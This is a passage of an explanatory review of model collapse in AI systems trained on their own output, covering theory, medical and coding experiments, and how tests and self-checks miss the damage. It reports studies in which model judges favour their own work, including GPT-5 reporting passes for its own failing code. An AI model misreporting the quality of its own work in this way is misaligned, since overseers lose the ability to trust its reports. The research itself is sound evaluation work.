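Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the studies with the most alarming results make unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers delete their old data. They expect that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit as models train on accumulating data. They do expect some real tail data to be lost, but consider it unclear how much and how quickly. Schaeffer and a co-author also worked on the accumulation study, so this isn't a neutral review. But their forecast about tails is more credible because it goes against their otherwise reassuring conclusions.

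One gap in the argument is that developers filter a large pool of data and train on only part of it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, test loss seemed to stabilise in experiments that trained each model on a sample from the accumulated pool, but at the time no one had proved that it must.

### One outside record in every generation

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a result on model collapse by researchers in London, Trondheim and Trieste. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding a single human-made data point can prevent collapse, even if a model generated all the other data. *Lost in Retraining*, the preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), sets out the mathematics. But the outside data point is added in every round of training, and the theory covers only exponential families, which are fairly simple statistical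 models in which a few averages of the data determine the fit.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts, is one of their examples. Suppose a clinic sees an average of four patients a month with a certain disease, and a model generates monthly counts for training the next model. In a closed loop, the fitted mean drifts at random. Eventually a sample contains only zeros, so the next model's mean is zero and every later model produces only zeros.

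Now suppose each generation also receives one real monthly count. The fitted mean can no longer collapse to zero permanently, because a real count above zero soon arrives and raises it. By Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the mean then fluctuates around the true value of four with a variance of 4/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of real records per generation. With one real record, the mean is typically off by about 1.4, however many synthetic records the developers add. This is no more accurate than fitting a model once to two real records. With 100 real records per generation, the mean is typically off by 0.14.

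Adding a single outside record per generation does even less for rare cases. If a disease appears in one record out of a thousand, the outside record will mention it about once in a thousand generations.

Like outside data, a prior can stop the drift, by building an assumption about plausible parameter values into the fit. This worked in a simple model of a magnet. In the Poisson example, a prior that favoured small means did not stabilise the loop, although outside data did.

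Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes and operate in a very different regime. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* suggests that the work will give computer scientists tools to prevent collapse in larger models, but that is a hope for now.

### Loops among several models

Most of this theory follows one model and its descendants, but developers also train models on the output of other developers' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A source that never changes counts as stable, whether natural data or a model that developers have stopped updating. The paper defines collapse as a model's error growing without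 limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

For linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, the shape of the network provably determines which models collapse. A model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a group that has no stable source of its own.

In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data and the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if natural data makes up 99 percent of the fourth model's training set. By contrast, a model trained entirely on synthetic data can be safe if all the data traces back to stable sources.

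Adding one training link can make a whole group of models collapse. Suppose a fixed teacher model supplies training data to several students, directly or through other students. If its developers start updating the teacher only on one student's output, the two models form a closed loop and collapse. Every model that learns from them also collapses, even one with its own supply of natural data.

These results cover infinitely many rounds and assume that every source keeps at least a fixed minimum share of the training data. A 1 percent share from an unstable group might take a very long time to matter. Large developers probably avoid the dangerous case currently, since they all train on big archives of human text. But the theorem shows that a developer can't judge a mixture's safety from its human share alone, because the origin of the synthetic data matters too.

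Models may also become more alike without any training. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool and added a sentence about the future of Bitcoin. After 60 rounds, a measure of the difference in meaning between the models' answers had fallen from more than 20 to about 5, and each model's own answers had also become less varied. The original posts were still in the pool, but they made up only a tenth of it. This suggests that old texts can lose influence as new ones accumulate, even when none are removed. The experiment is only weak evidence about training, because it covered one question and the models read the posts without being trained on them.

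### Who pays for fresh knowledge?

All of these remedies need data from outside the loop. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how much difference fresh data makes and asked who would keep producing it.

Le repeatedly trained a simple word-prediction model on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. With no fresh text, the training data kept 20 percent of its rare words after twelve generations. It kept 49 percent when a tenth of each new dataset was fresh, 75 percent with three tenths and 86 percent with half. The last three figures are higher than fresh text alone would produce, because the model also copies some rare words from earlier fresh text.

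Keeping all past datasets preserved every rare word, because the original text stayed in the training data. Perplexity on human text still rose by about 30 percent, so keeping a word in the data doesn't guarantee that the model predicts it as well as before.

Another weakness of old data is that facts change. Starting each model from its predecessor's parameters helps it retain rare facts, but also facts that are no longer true. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to a city, and moved some of them between generations. When 40 percent moved each time and 30 percent of the training data was fresh, language models that inherited their predecessor's parameters named an outdated city for 21 percent of the people. The figure was 8 percent for models that started again from the original pretrained parameters, and at most 3 percent with entirely fresh data. When nobody moved, inheriting parameters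 was a clear advantage.

Le then used Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Learning something first-hand takes more effort than copying it, so copying spreads. But copied knowledge goes out of date, and the more people copy, the fewer are left to discover what has changed. Copying stops spreading when it benefits people no more than first-hand learning does, and the population is then no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

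In Le's version, a correct answer is worth 1, finding it out subtracts *c*, and asking an AI model subtracts nothing, so people who find out for themselves earn 1 − *c* and people who ask earn the model's accuracy. If the model is more accurate than 1 − *c*, more people ask it, fewer produce fresh text, and the next model gets worse. If it is less accurate, people go back to finding out for themselves. The accuracy settles at 1 − *c*, or 70 percent if *c* is 0.3.

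Suppose 5 percent of facts change per generation and copying is otherwise perfect. In that case, about 12 percent of the training text has to be fresh. As models write more of the text directly, more people must keep finding things out for themselves to maintain the model's accuracy. If models write 30 percent of the text, about 18 percent of people must do this, and if models write 60 percent, about 31 percent must.

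The strict paradox depends on learning being equally hard for everyone. When the difficulty varies, people who find learning hard do benefit from the model. Easy checking helps more. If checking the model's answer lowers a person's payoff by only 0.05, and they look up the truth only when the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. These figures come from equations and simulations, and Le has not tested this part with real users. They also leave out fresh information from machines, such as sensors. But the argument does point to a weakness in the other theories, most of which treat fresh data as always available.

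### Synthetic data in large-scale pretraining

In practice, synthetic data has often helped. The largest comparison here is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 language models to compare ordinary web text with web text rephrased by a model, textbook-style text generated by a model, and mixtures.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
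|---|---|
| One third rephrased text, two thirds web text | Reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger data budgets |
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| Textbook-style synthetic text only | Notably higher loss in many subject areas, especially with small data budgets |

The best share of rephrased text depended on model size and the amount of data, but it tended towards about 30 percent. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data.

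These results fit the theory fairly well. A rephrased page takes its content from an existing page, so information still enters from outside the generator. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach for mathematics that turns existing pretraining documents into new training examples. Rephrasing also makes the gap *c*² small if the model preserves the meaning. Textbook-style text takes more of its content from the generator, and it did worse when used alone.

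But validation loss can fall faster even if there is an error floor. The mixture might reach a given loss sooner and still level off at a slightly worse value with far more data. Also, the Meta study tested a single pass from a generator to a student, rather than a loop in which the student generates data for the next model.

Developers have now run something closer to the full loop for several years, some with trillions of synthetic tokens, and leading models have kept improving. Live Science noted that no one had seen model collapse in a deployed AI system. This is strong evidence against the prediction that synthetic data would soon make new models useless, but weaker evidence that synthetic data does no harm. Developers also increased computing power, improved their training methods and filtered their data better over the same period, and those gains could easily hide modest harm from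 synthetic data.

They could make a loss in rare cases even harder to see. Neither the Meta results nor the general progress of leading models shows what happened to one-in-a-thousand cases over successive generations.

Mixing human text into each generation's data limits the damage. Suppose one third of the data is synthetic and the generator never mentions a particular rare disease. The human text still mentions it in every generation, so on average the disease appears at two thirds of its true frequency, and the loss doesn't compound. Rephrasing source pages would probably preserve more mentions, because those pages include the disease.

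This limit holds only if the other two thirds are human text. In Pew's study, 35 percent of recent web pages showed signs of AI writing. If a developer took the two thirds entirely from a similar mix of pages, and the AI-marked ones never mentioned the disease either, its frequency could fall to about 43 percent of the true value.

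## Do ordinary tests show the damage?

Developers test a model before they release it, and they normally look for the cause if its scores drop. Some tests are better than others at catching the damage from training on a model's own output. In laboratory experiments with this kind of training, comparisons with human-produced data have usually revealed the damage, while measures based only on the model's output have often missed it. Some of those measures improved as the model got worse.

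### Confident answers, falling accuracy

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how repeatedly training a model on its own output affects its factual knowledge. They had Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, continue short passages from Wikipedia. These continuations made up 25, 50 or 100 percent of the next generation's training data, and real passages made up the rest. Each generation trained for only half a pass through its data, so that the changes would be gradual enough to follow.

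The knowledge test used 500 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 100 each on global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The model had to reply with a short answer instead of a letter, but the prompt still listed the four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

Keisha and colleagues divide the decline into three stages. During knowledge preservation, the model follows the requested format and its answers remain reliable. During knowledge collapse, it still follows the format and assigns its answers a high probability, but more of them are wrong. In the last stage, instruction-following collapse, accuracy falls to 28 percent or less and the output becomes incoherent. With 25 percent synthetic text, knowledge collapse began late in the run, and with 50 percent it began about halfway through. The all-synthetic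 model reached it within a few generations and then entered the last stage.

One question gives the model a passage about Hernando Cortés and asks what the Spanish wanted in America. The correct option is that they wanted to expand Spanish territory. In the run with 25 percent synthetic text, the original model chose it with a probability of 0.999, and generation 4 still chose it with 0.945. Generation 6 answered, with a probability of 0.936, that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, and began its justification with "The text explicitly states". Someone who hadn't read the passage would have had no reason to doubt this answer. In the all-synthetic run, the failure was obvious because generation 6 produced a fragment about "the Holy Church of the Holy Cross" instead of an answer.

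The paper's main sample question, about religion in ancient India, is a poor illustration of lost knowledge because the original model already got it wrong. Generation 1 answered correctly in all three runs. With 25 percent synthetic text, the model was still correct in generation 6 but had returned to the original mistake by generation 11. The Cortés example is also flawed because the paper lists a wrong answer from the original model for the all-synthetic run and a correct one for the other two, although all three runs started from the same model.

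The average scores are better evidence because chance typically moves a score on 500 questions by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for a single subject with 100 questions. Small changes from one generation to the next could therefore be chance, but a fall to nearly the level of guessing is far too large for chance to explain. The experiment covered only one small model, though, and larger models might decline at a different rate or in a different way.

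The wording of the test also mattered. On US history, with 50 percent synthetic text, accuracy collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but held up until about generation 8 with the short-answer format. The order in which the formats failed is more trustworthy than the exact scores, because the paper reports a mean accuracy of 72 percent for short answers, but the scale on its graph of the same experiment ends at 35 percent.

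When Keisha and colleagues restricted the training loop to passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84. Over 15 generations, it fell by less than 1 point instead of almost 13. Other subjects did not benefit, so a developer who tests a model only on the subject it trains on could miss losses elsewhere.

### Radiology reports that leave out the disease

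The most detailed study of this training loop in a particular profession comes from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real medical records and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained four more generations, each only on the output of the one before. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so the damage could only have come through the data.

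In one experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. It was given the real images in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic, but the share of unique reports still fell from 96.2 to 0.9 percent over four generations. If the model wrote one report per X-ray, there were only about 90 different reports by the end. The average length stayed at about 68 words, so a check on length would not have detected the change.

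The reports also missed more serious disease. Average detection of five serious findings, such as fluid around the lungs, fell from 80 to 8 percent. False reassurance, where a report gives no acute findings although the X-ray shows something serious, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. Invented findings stayed at around 20 percent. A developer who tracked only invented findings would therefore have missed the growing harm, which was omission.

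Omissions are hard to spot because the report contains nothing suspicious to check. At the final rate of false reassurance, a radiologist who compared five reports with their X-rays, all of which showed serious disease, would have about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one such error. Someone who read a single report without the image would have almost no chance of catching it. Reading several reports side by side would also expose the problem, because they would be nearly identical, but in a hospital they may go to different doctors.

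In a separate loop, GPT-2 trained on text alone, starting from 216,307 real radiology reports. By the last generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, while common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. Sampling theory predicts this loss of rare cases.

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to correct 100 discharge summaries, which tell patients and other doctors what happened during a hospital stay. Each of four model generations had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which generation had written which. They rewrote 56.8 percent of the text from the first generation, which had trained on real summaries, 65.4 percent from the second, and about 88 percent from the last two.

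The physicians found the damage when their job was to make each summary safe to use. He and colleagues argue that busy doctors would let fluent but unsafe text through. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test hurried review. The first generation was also weak to begin with, since physicians had to rewrite more than half of its text even though no synthetic data had entered the loop yet.

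The speed of the decline is a poor guide to what would happen in a real hospital. The models were small or old by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. The main runs received no new records, whereas doctors keep writing them. The text-generation settings also favoured common phrases. The X-ray model used beam search, which did far more damage than plain sampling in experiments by Drayson and colleagues.

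Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The overall safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a 55 percent drop, but the text elsewhere gives the drop as 70 percent. The share of X-rays that the first model labeled normal is 60 percent in one place and 40.1 percent in another. Detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82 to 30 percent in one analysis and rises from 34.2 to 95.2 percent in another.

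The rise in pneumothorax may be an error in the test. The share of normal reports in the last generation was also 95.2 percent. He and colleagues describe a program that detects findings by searching for their names and checking the preceding 30 characters for a negation. In a common phrase such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" comes 45 characters before the last word, so the program would miss it. If the same program produced the higher figures, it could have counted thousands of normal reports as showing collapsed lungs. The evidence for omission doesn't depend on pneumothorax, since detection of the other four serious findings fell below 10 percent.

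### More words, less medicine

Loss of variety is one of the best-known signs of model collapse, so a developer might watch the size of a model's vocabulary. This would have revealed the damage in the radiology text, where the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, but it would have been misleading for notes from an eye clinic. He et al. trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, and over four generations the vocabulary of its notes grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, while the terms doctors use to tell types of glaucoma apart became 78.5 percent less frequent. Much of the new vocabulary had nothing to do with medicine.

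The repetition penalty that He and colleagues used, which makes the model less likely to reuse words it has already written, may have contributed to this growth. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, tested such a penalty on a smaller Qwen model. Over nine generations of otherwise plain sampling, the number of different words rose by 36 percent with the penalty and fell by 26 percent without it. Nobody has run the eye-clinic experiment without the penalty, so how much it contributed there is unknown.

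Even without a penalty, two reasonable measures of variety can give opposite results. When Srivastava repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own text, the number of different words in a 13,000-word sample fell by 24 percent. But the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same also fell by almost half, which normally indicates more variety. This happened mainly because the model used a few very common words less often. For example, "the" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent of the text. The model's perplexity on real text became 3.8 times as high.

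Sample size also mattered. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the ninth generation used more distinct words than the original model. Only samples of 8,000 words or more showed the loss of vocabulary in all five repetitions. Someone reading a few pages could therefore have concluded that the vocabulary had grown.

An alarm based on these measures can also go off when nothing is wrong. Srivastava set one to trigger when the two kinds of variety moved apart, and it flagged models that had trained on human text and become better at predicting it. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several measures of variety for a stated sample size, along with an independent measure of quality.

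Text can look more sophisticated as it deteriorates. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, ran GPT-2 through ten rounds of training on its own output. Words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, and a standard measure of grammatical complexity rose by 45 percent. Question marks fell by 92 percent and passive constructions by 56 percent. The model's perplexity on its own text dropped from 41.2 to 13.1, which means only that its output had become more predictable to it, though the drop could be mistaken for progress.

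*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This score stayed near its maximum even as three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations, because every piece of nonsense was different. By the third generation, 93 percent of the samples from one of these models, Granite-3.3-2B, contained long runs of symbols. Perplexity calculated with a separate model did show the change.

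Liu and Han also found that a mistake in setting up experiments can make collapse look much faster than it is. Language models use random numbers to choose words, and a fixed "seed" makes a program repeat the same numbers. In some setups, every request in a batch receives the same random numbers, and so does every later generation, so the same phrases become more likely each time. For one model, this cut the share of unique four-word sequences from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, while changing the seed each generation kept it at 0.95. At least one published experiment shared seeds in this way, and Liu and Han didn't check how many others did.

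### Adding real records and filtering synthetic ones

He et al. tested several remedies with GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports per generation. In the closed loop, perplexity on real reports rose from about 5.4 to 211.5, while perplexity on the model's own reports ended at 1.08, close to the minimum of 1. With 25 percent real reports in each generation, perplexity on real reports reached only 8.19. It was 6.81 with 50 percent and 6.21 with 75 percent.

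By this measure, a quarter of real data prevented nearly all the damage. But that model's reports contained only 43 different words, compared with 62 in the closed loop and 6,025 originally. The two results are compatible because a model can assign reasonable probabilities to a wide range of real reports and still generate the same few phrases. A developer who relied on perplexity alone would have overestimated how well the remedy worked.

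Filtering helped somewhat. He and colleagues kept the three quarters of the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and gave more weight to real reports that were unlike the rest. They measured similarity with a separate model, GPT-2 Large. With 25 percent real data, filtering raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words and the density of medical terms from 48.8 to 64.7 percent of the original level. Perplexity on real reports hardly changed. For generated X-ray images, filtering improved a standard quality score by 40 percent, nearly as much as doubling the share of real images to 50 percent did.

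Generating more synthetic reports did not help. When the dataset grew to 25,000 reports by the last generation, perplexity on real text was 346.6, compared with 211.5 in the fixed-size loop. He et al. conclude that the extra volume made the damage worse, but the difference could be due to chance because the results varied so much (the 211.5 figure had a standard deviation of 209).

One study suggests that at least 50 to 75 percent real data may be necessary for substantial protection. That range comes from small models under harsh conditions, and it depended on the measure even within the study. For generated X-rays, 50 percent real data restored the original balance of men and women, but with 25 percent, the error in patients' ages was slightly larger than with no real data. Srivastava found that with 10 percent real text, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 50 to 82 over nine generations. The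 worst run without real text reached 2,189, but it also excluded more of the less likely words during generation, so real data doesn't account for the whole difference.

### Which measures revealed the damage?

The table compares the main measures, using the results from He and colleagues, Keisha and colleagues and Liu.

| Measure | Result in the experiments | Did it reveal the damage? |
|---|---|---|
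| Perplexity on the model's own text | Fell by 68 percent for GPT-2 and ended near its minimum for radiology reports | No, it improved |
| Perplexity on real text | Rose 39-fold in the closed radiology loop | Yes, but it looked nearly normal with 25 percent real data while the output remained very repetitive |
| Vocabulary size | Fell in radiology reports and more than tripled in eye-clinic notes | Only in some cases |
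| Average accuracy | Fell almost to the level of guessing in the all-synthetic MMLU run | Yes, when the damage was widespread |
| Accuracy on rare cases | Not measured directly, but several less common findings vanished from radiology reports | Probably, if the test contains enough such cases |
| Expert editing | Rewriting rose from about 57 to 88 percent | Yes, but it required physicians to correct every summary |

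Ordinary benchmarks do show severe damage. *ForTIFAI* (2025) found falling scores for LLaMA and Gemma models on common tests. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), four programming models solved almost none of the problems on an outside benchmark after five rounds of training. But averages can hide the loss of rare cases, so *SynthSentry* (2026) favours measures that are sensitive to them for detecting synthetic training data.

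Neither of the two main experiments tested rare cases well. Most of the serious X-ray findings that He and colleagues tracked are fairly common in hospital patients, and MMLU questions cover standard exam material. A test of rare diseases would need many examples of each. If a model's accuracy on one disease fell from 80 to 60 percent, a test with ten cases would show only two extra errors on average, which could easily be due to chance.

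### Tests that drift with the model

A test can also miss damage when its answer key comes from earlier models' output. Suppose a hospital scores each new model against the previous model's reports. The first model finds 80 percent of the disease cases that doctors diagnosed, and each later model finds 80 percent of those its predecessor reported. Every model scores 80 percent, so the test shows no decline. But the first four models find 80, 64, 51 and 41 percent of the cases the doctors diagnosed. Perplexity on a model's own text has the same weakness, because the test text changes along with the model.

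*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a related problem in statistical models with thousands of variables. Analysts often start by keeping only the variables most closely related to the outcome they want to predict. Zhang and Chen used a dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, and had each generation of a model supply the outcomes for the next. The selected variables drifted away from those that would have been selected using the real outcomes. Predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real outcomes, because it could no longer use the discarded variables. Zhang and Chen detected the loss by testing on real outcomes they had set aside.

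Developers also use language models to write test questions and grade the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation test and grade all three models on it. The tests covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have relatively little training text. On average, each model ranked itself first.

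Part of this advantage came from the test texts. In these languages, each model tended to repeat its own phrases and patterns, which were easier for it to translate than for its competitors. A model's texts were also easier for it to translate when it wrote a reference translation along with them. The bias grew when the model also graded the results. Xu and colleagues focused on these languages because the models score almost perfectly in more widely used ones, which makes any bias there hard to measure. But *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they generate themselves.

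This matters especially for rare cases. A model that has stopped writing about a rare disease is unlikely to write a test question about it, so its test would not show the loss.

Using another model as the judge doesn't always solve the problem. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same student model on 30,000 answers from different teachers, then had the teachers judge the students. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, each judge gave its own student a win rate on average 23.6 percent above the mean of the two judges' ratings. If that mean was 50 percent, for example, the judge would give its own student about 62 percent. The bias was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

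The judge's bias toward the student grew with the share of synthetic data in the student's training. This bias is also harder to notice than a model's preference for its own answers, because the student may have a different name and come from a different company. Unless the developer discloses where the training data came from, an outsider may not know that the two models are related. A fixed set of questions with answers checked by people avoids this problem, though it can still leave out rare cases.

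### Hidden first, obvious later

Damage doesn't necessarily become harder to see with each generation. In Keisha and colleagues' all-synthetic run, the model first gave mostly well-formed answers, then confident wrong ones, and finally gibberish. The harm grew throughout, but readers were least likely to recognise it while the answers still looked normal.

Suppose a reviewer without an answer key reads ten answers. In the middle stage, 60 percent of the answers are wrong, but the reviewer recognises only one wrong answer in fifty, so they have about an 11 percent chance of finding any error. In the last stage, nearly every answer is gibberish that anyone would recognise, so they are almost certain to notice. The exact numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a harm can stay hard to see for several generations and then suddenly become obvious.

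Adding real data can lengthen the period when the damage is hidden. In the main MMLU experiment, only the model trained entirely on synthetic text went on to produce incoherent text. The models trained on 25 or 50 percent synthetic text declined more slowly and kept giving well-formed wrong answers. Real data is still worth adding because it reduces the damage, but it may also prevent the gibberish that would have alerted people to the remaining errors. Most developers train on mixtures, so they should not expect a loop to fail so obviously.

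Automatic tests can mislead even when the damage is obvious. Keisha and colleagues used a language model to score whether each response agreed with the correct answer. Late in the all-synthetic run, the score started to rise again because long stretches of gibberish shared words with the correct answers.

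## What happens when the model also checks its own data?

Developers usually generate more data than they need and keep only what passes a check. This filtering helps if the check accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. When the model checks its own outputs, that difference can shrink or disappear.

### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a model writes program *c* for task *x* with probability *p*(*c*|*x*), and a check accepts that program with probability *r*(*x*,*c*). Among the accepted programs, the share of *c* is

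*q*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*|*x*) × *r*(*x*,*c*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the overall acceptance rate for the task. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one. The next model then trains on *q* instead of *p*.

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, 30 percent run but give wrong answers, and 20 percent don't compile. A compile check removes only the programs that don't compile, so 62.5 percent of the programs left in the data are correct and 37.5 percent give wrong answers. The share that give wrong answers goes up because those programs compile, just as correct ones do, and the check keeps all of them.

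Suppose the model checks its own programs and accepts 90 percent of each kind. Out of 100 programs, it keeps 45 correct ones, 27 that give wrong answers and 18 that don't compile. These make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the programs it keeps, the same shares as before the check.

The same thing happens whenever the acceptance probability is a constant, κ, for everything the model tends to write. The overall acceptance rate is then also κ, the two cancel, and *q* equals *p*. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao use this to prove that training with such a self-check is the same as training with no check. Even a check that rejects 90 percent of programs regardless of their quality leaves the mix unchanged, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a filter works.

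Few self-checks will be exactly constant. Song and colleagues also calculate how much an AI reviewer can distort the data if it stays close to a fixed standard. Suppose its acceptance probability never differs from the standard's by more than 0.05. If the standard would accept half of the model's programs, at most 10 percent of the accepted data differs from what the standard would have selected. If the model gets so bad that the standard would accept only a tenth of its programs, up to half of the accepted data can differ. To keep the distortion equally small, a reviewer therefore has to become more accurate as the model gets worse, which is hard for a model that reviews itself.

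### Four code models, five rounds

Song and colleagues tested this with four open code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a check selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers trained the model on those. They compared two fixed rules and two self-checks with training without a check. One rule accepted only programs that compile, and the other rejected short or repetitive ones. For the self-checks, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept either the quarter with the lowest perplexity or the quarter it rated most clearly "good" rather than "bad".

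The paper describes the fixed rules as "human-style" review, but they were entirely automatic and no person reviewed any of the code.

The main tests were HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short programming problems. Each problem has unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the start and after five rounds.

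| Model | Test | Start | No check | Compile check | Good/bad self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| SantaCoder | MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 | MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
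| Code Llama | HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| Code Llama | MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 14.8 |

Every model ended well below its starting point, whatever the check. The good/bad self-check gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, which fits poorly with the theory. On MBPP+, however, it did worse than no check for every model except SantaCoder. The compile check was not clearly the best either, and for StarCoder2 it did worse than no check on both tests.

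On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, each of those three models solved only three or four more problems with the self-check than with the next best method. Another experiment suggests that chance played a large part. Qwen2.5-Coder's final score on the original HumanEval was 23 percent of its starting value with the normal compile check, 4 percent when the researchers reversed 5 percent of the check's decisions at random, and 26 percent when they reversed 20 percent. Adding errors to a check should not improve the result, so differences of this size may be luck, and the ranking of the checks is much less certain than the general decline.

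The training data differed more clearly. In the fifth round, 33.4 percent of Qwen2.5-Coder's training programs ran when there was no check, 89.8 percent with the compile check and 32.0 percent with the self-check. The self-check had discarded 15,000 of 20,000 programs, but the programs it kept ran no more often than unchecked code.

These percentages are probably too high. In the paper's related analysis of 500 programs, a program counts as passing even if it stopped because a library was missing. Only 4.0 percent of unchecked programs ran without any error in round 5, and 11.4 percent of compile-checked programs did in round 10.

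The paper's conclusion that the self-check became a rubber stamp is less certain. The self-check couldn't tell which programs would run, but it may still have favoured some other quality that helped on HumanEval+. Its acceptance rate doesn't show whether it did, because the self-check was set to keep the top quarter in every round.

### Do model judges favour their own work?

A self-check may fail because the model prefers its own way of writing or makes the same mistake when checking as when writing. Some of the newest evidence comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one.

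All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answer, so the gap can't simply mean that some models write better answers. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the effect, and in simulated consultations with patients it was about half as large. But the measure only compares models with each other, so it can't show which judge was right.

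Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They had models judge whether pieces of code would pass unit tests. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to report a pass for its own code as for an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its errors were rare but heavily concentrated on its own work. Most other judges showed a much smaller bias, and two showed none. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models judging image captions also preferred their own output.

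A model doesn't have to recognise its own code to make this kind of error, because it may misread the task the same way twice. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, the cause was the question's difficulty, not who had written the answer.

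With this control, about half of the results reproduced from earlier studies lost statistical significance. Llama 3.1 8B's apparent preference on a reading test disappeared, while about half of Gemma 2 9B's preference on open-ended questions remained. Both models are older than those in the medical study, which did not use this control.

A wrong answer can get into the training data because the model favours its own output or because it makes the same error when checking. Using an unrelated model as the judge removes the favouritism, but not errors that both models make. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

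### How good does a check have to be?

Even an imperfect check can help a lot, because models often produce good answers but can't identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. For 60.4 percent of the problems, at least one candidate was within 1 percent of the right answer. When the model chose the candidate with the lowest perplexity, it was right only 19.2 percent of the time.

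They also calculated how good a check must be in a simple case, where a model learns to sort items into two classes from labels that another model produced. Suppose a fraction *p* of the labels is wrong. The check keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. It therefore keeps (1 − *p*)φ correct labels for every *p*ψ wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if correct labels are in the majority, which means

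*p* < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

With no check, or with a self-check that accepts correct and wrong labels equally often, ψ equals φ and the limit is 50 percent. If a check keeps every correct label and a tenth of the wrong ones, the limit rises to about 91 percent, so training can succeed even if nine in ten labels were wrong before checking.

In practice, the limit is easier to pass because errors cluster in particular subjects. A model might be right 95 percent of the time overall but wrong 60 percent of the time about one rare disease. Its unchecked data on that disease could then be past the limit even though the average looks safe.

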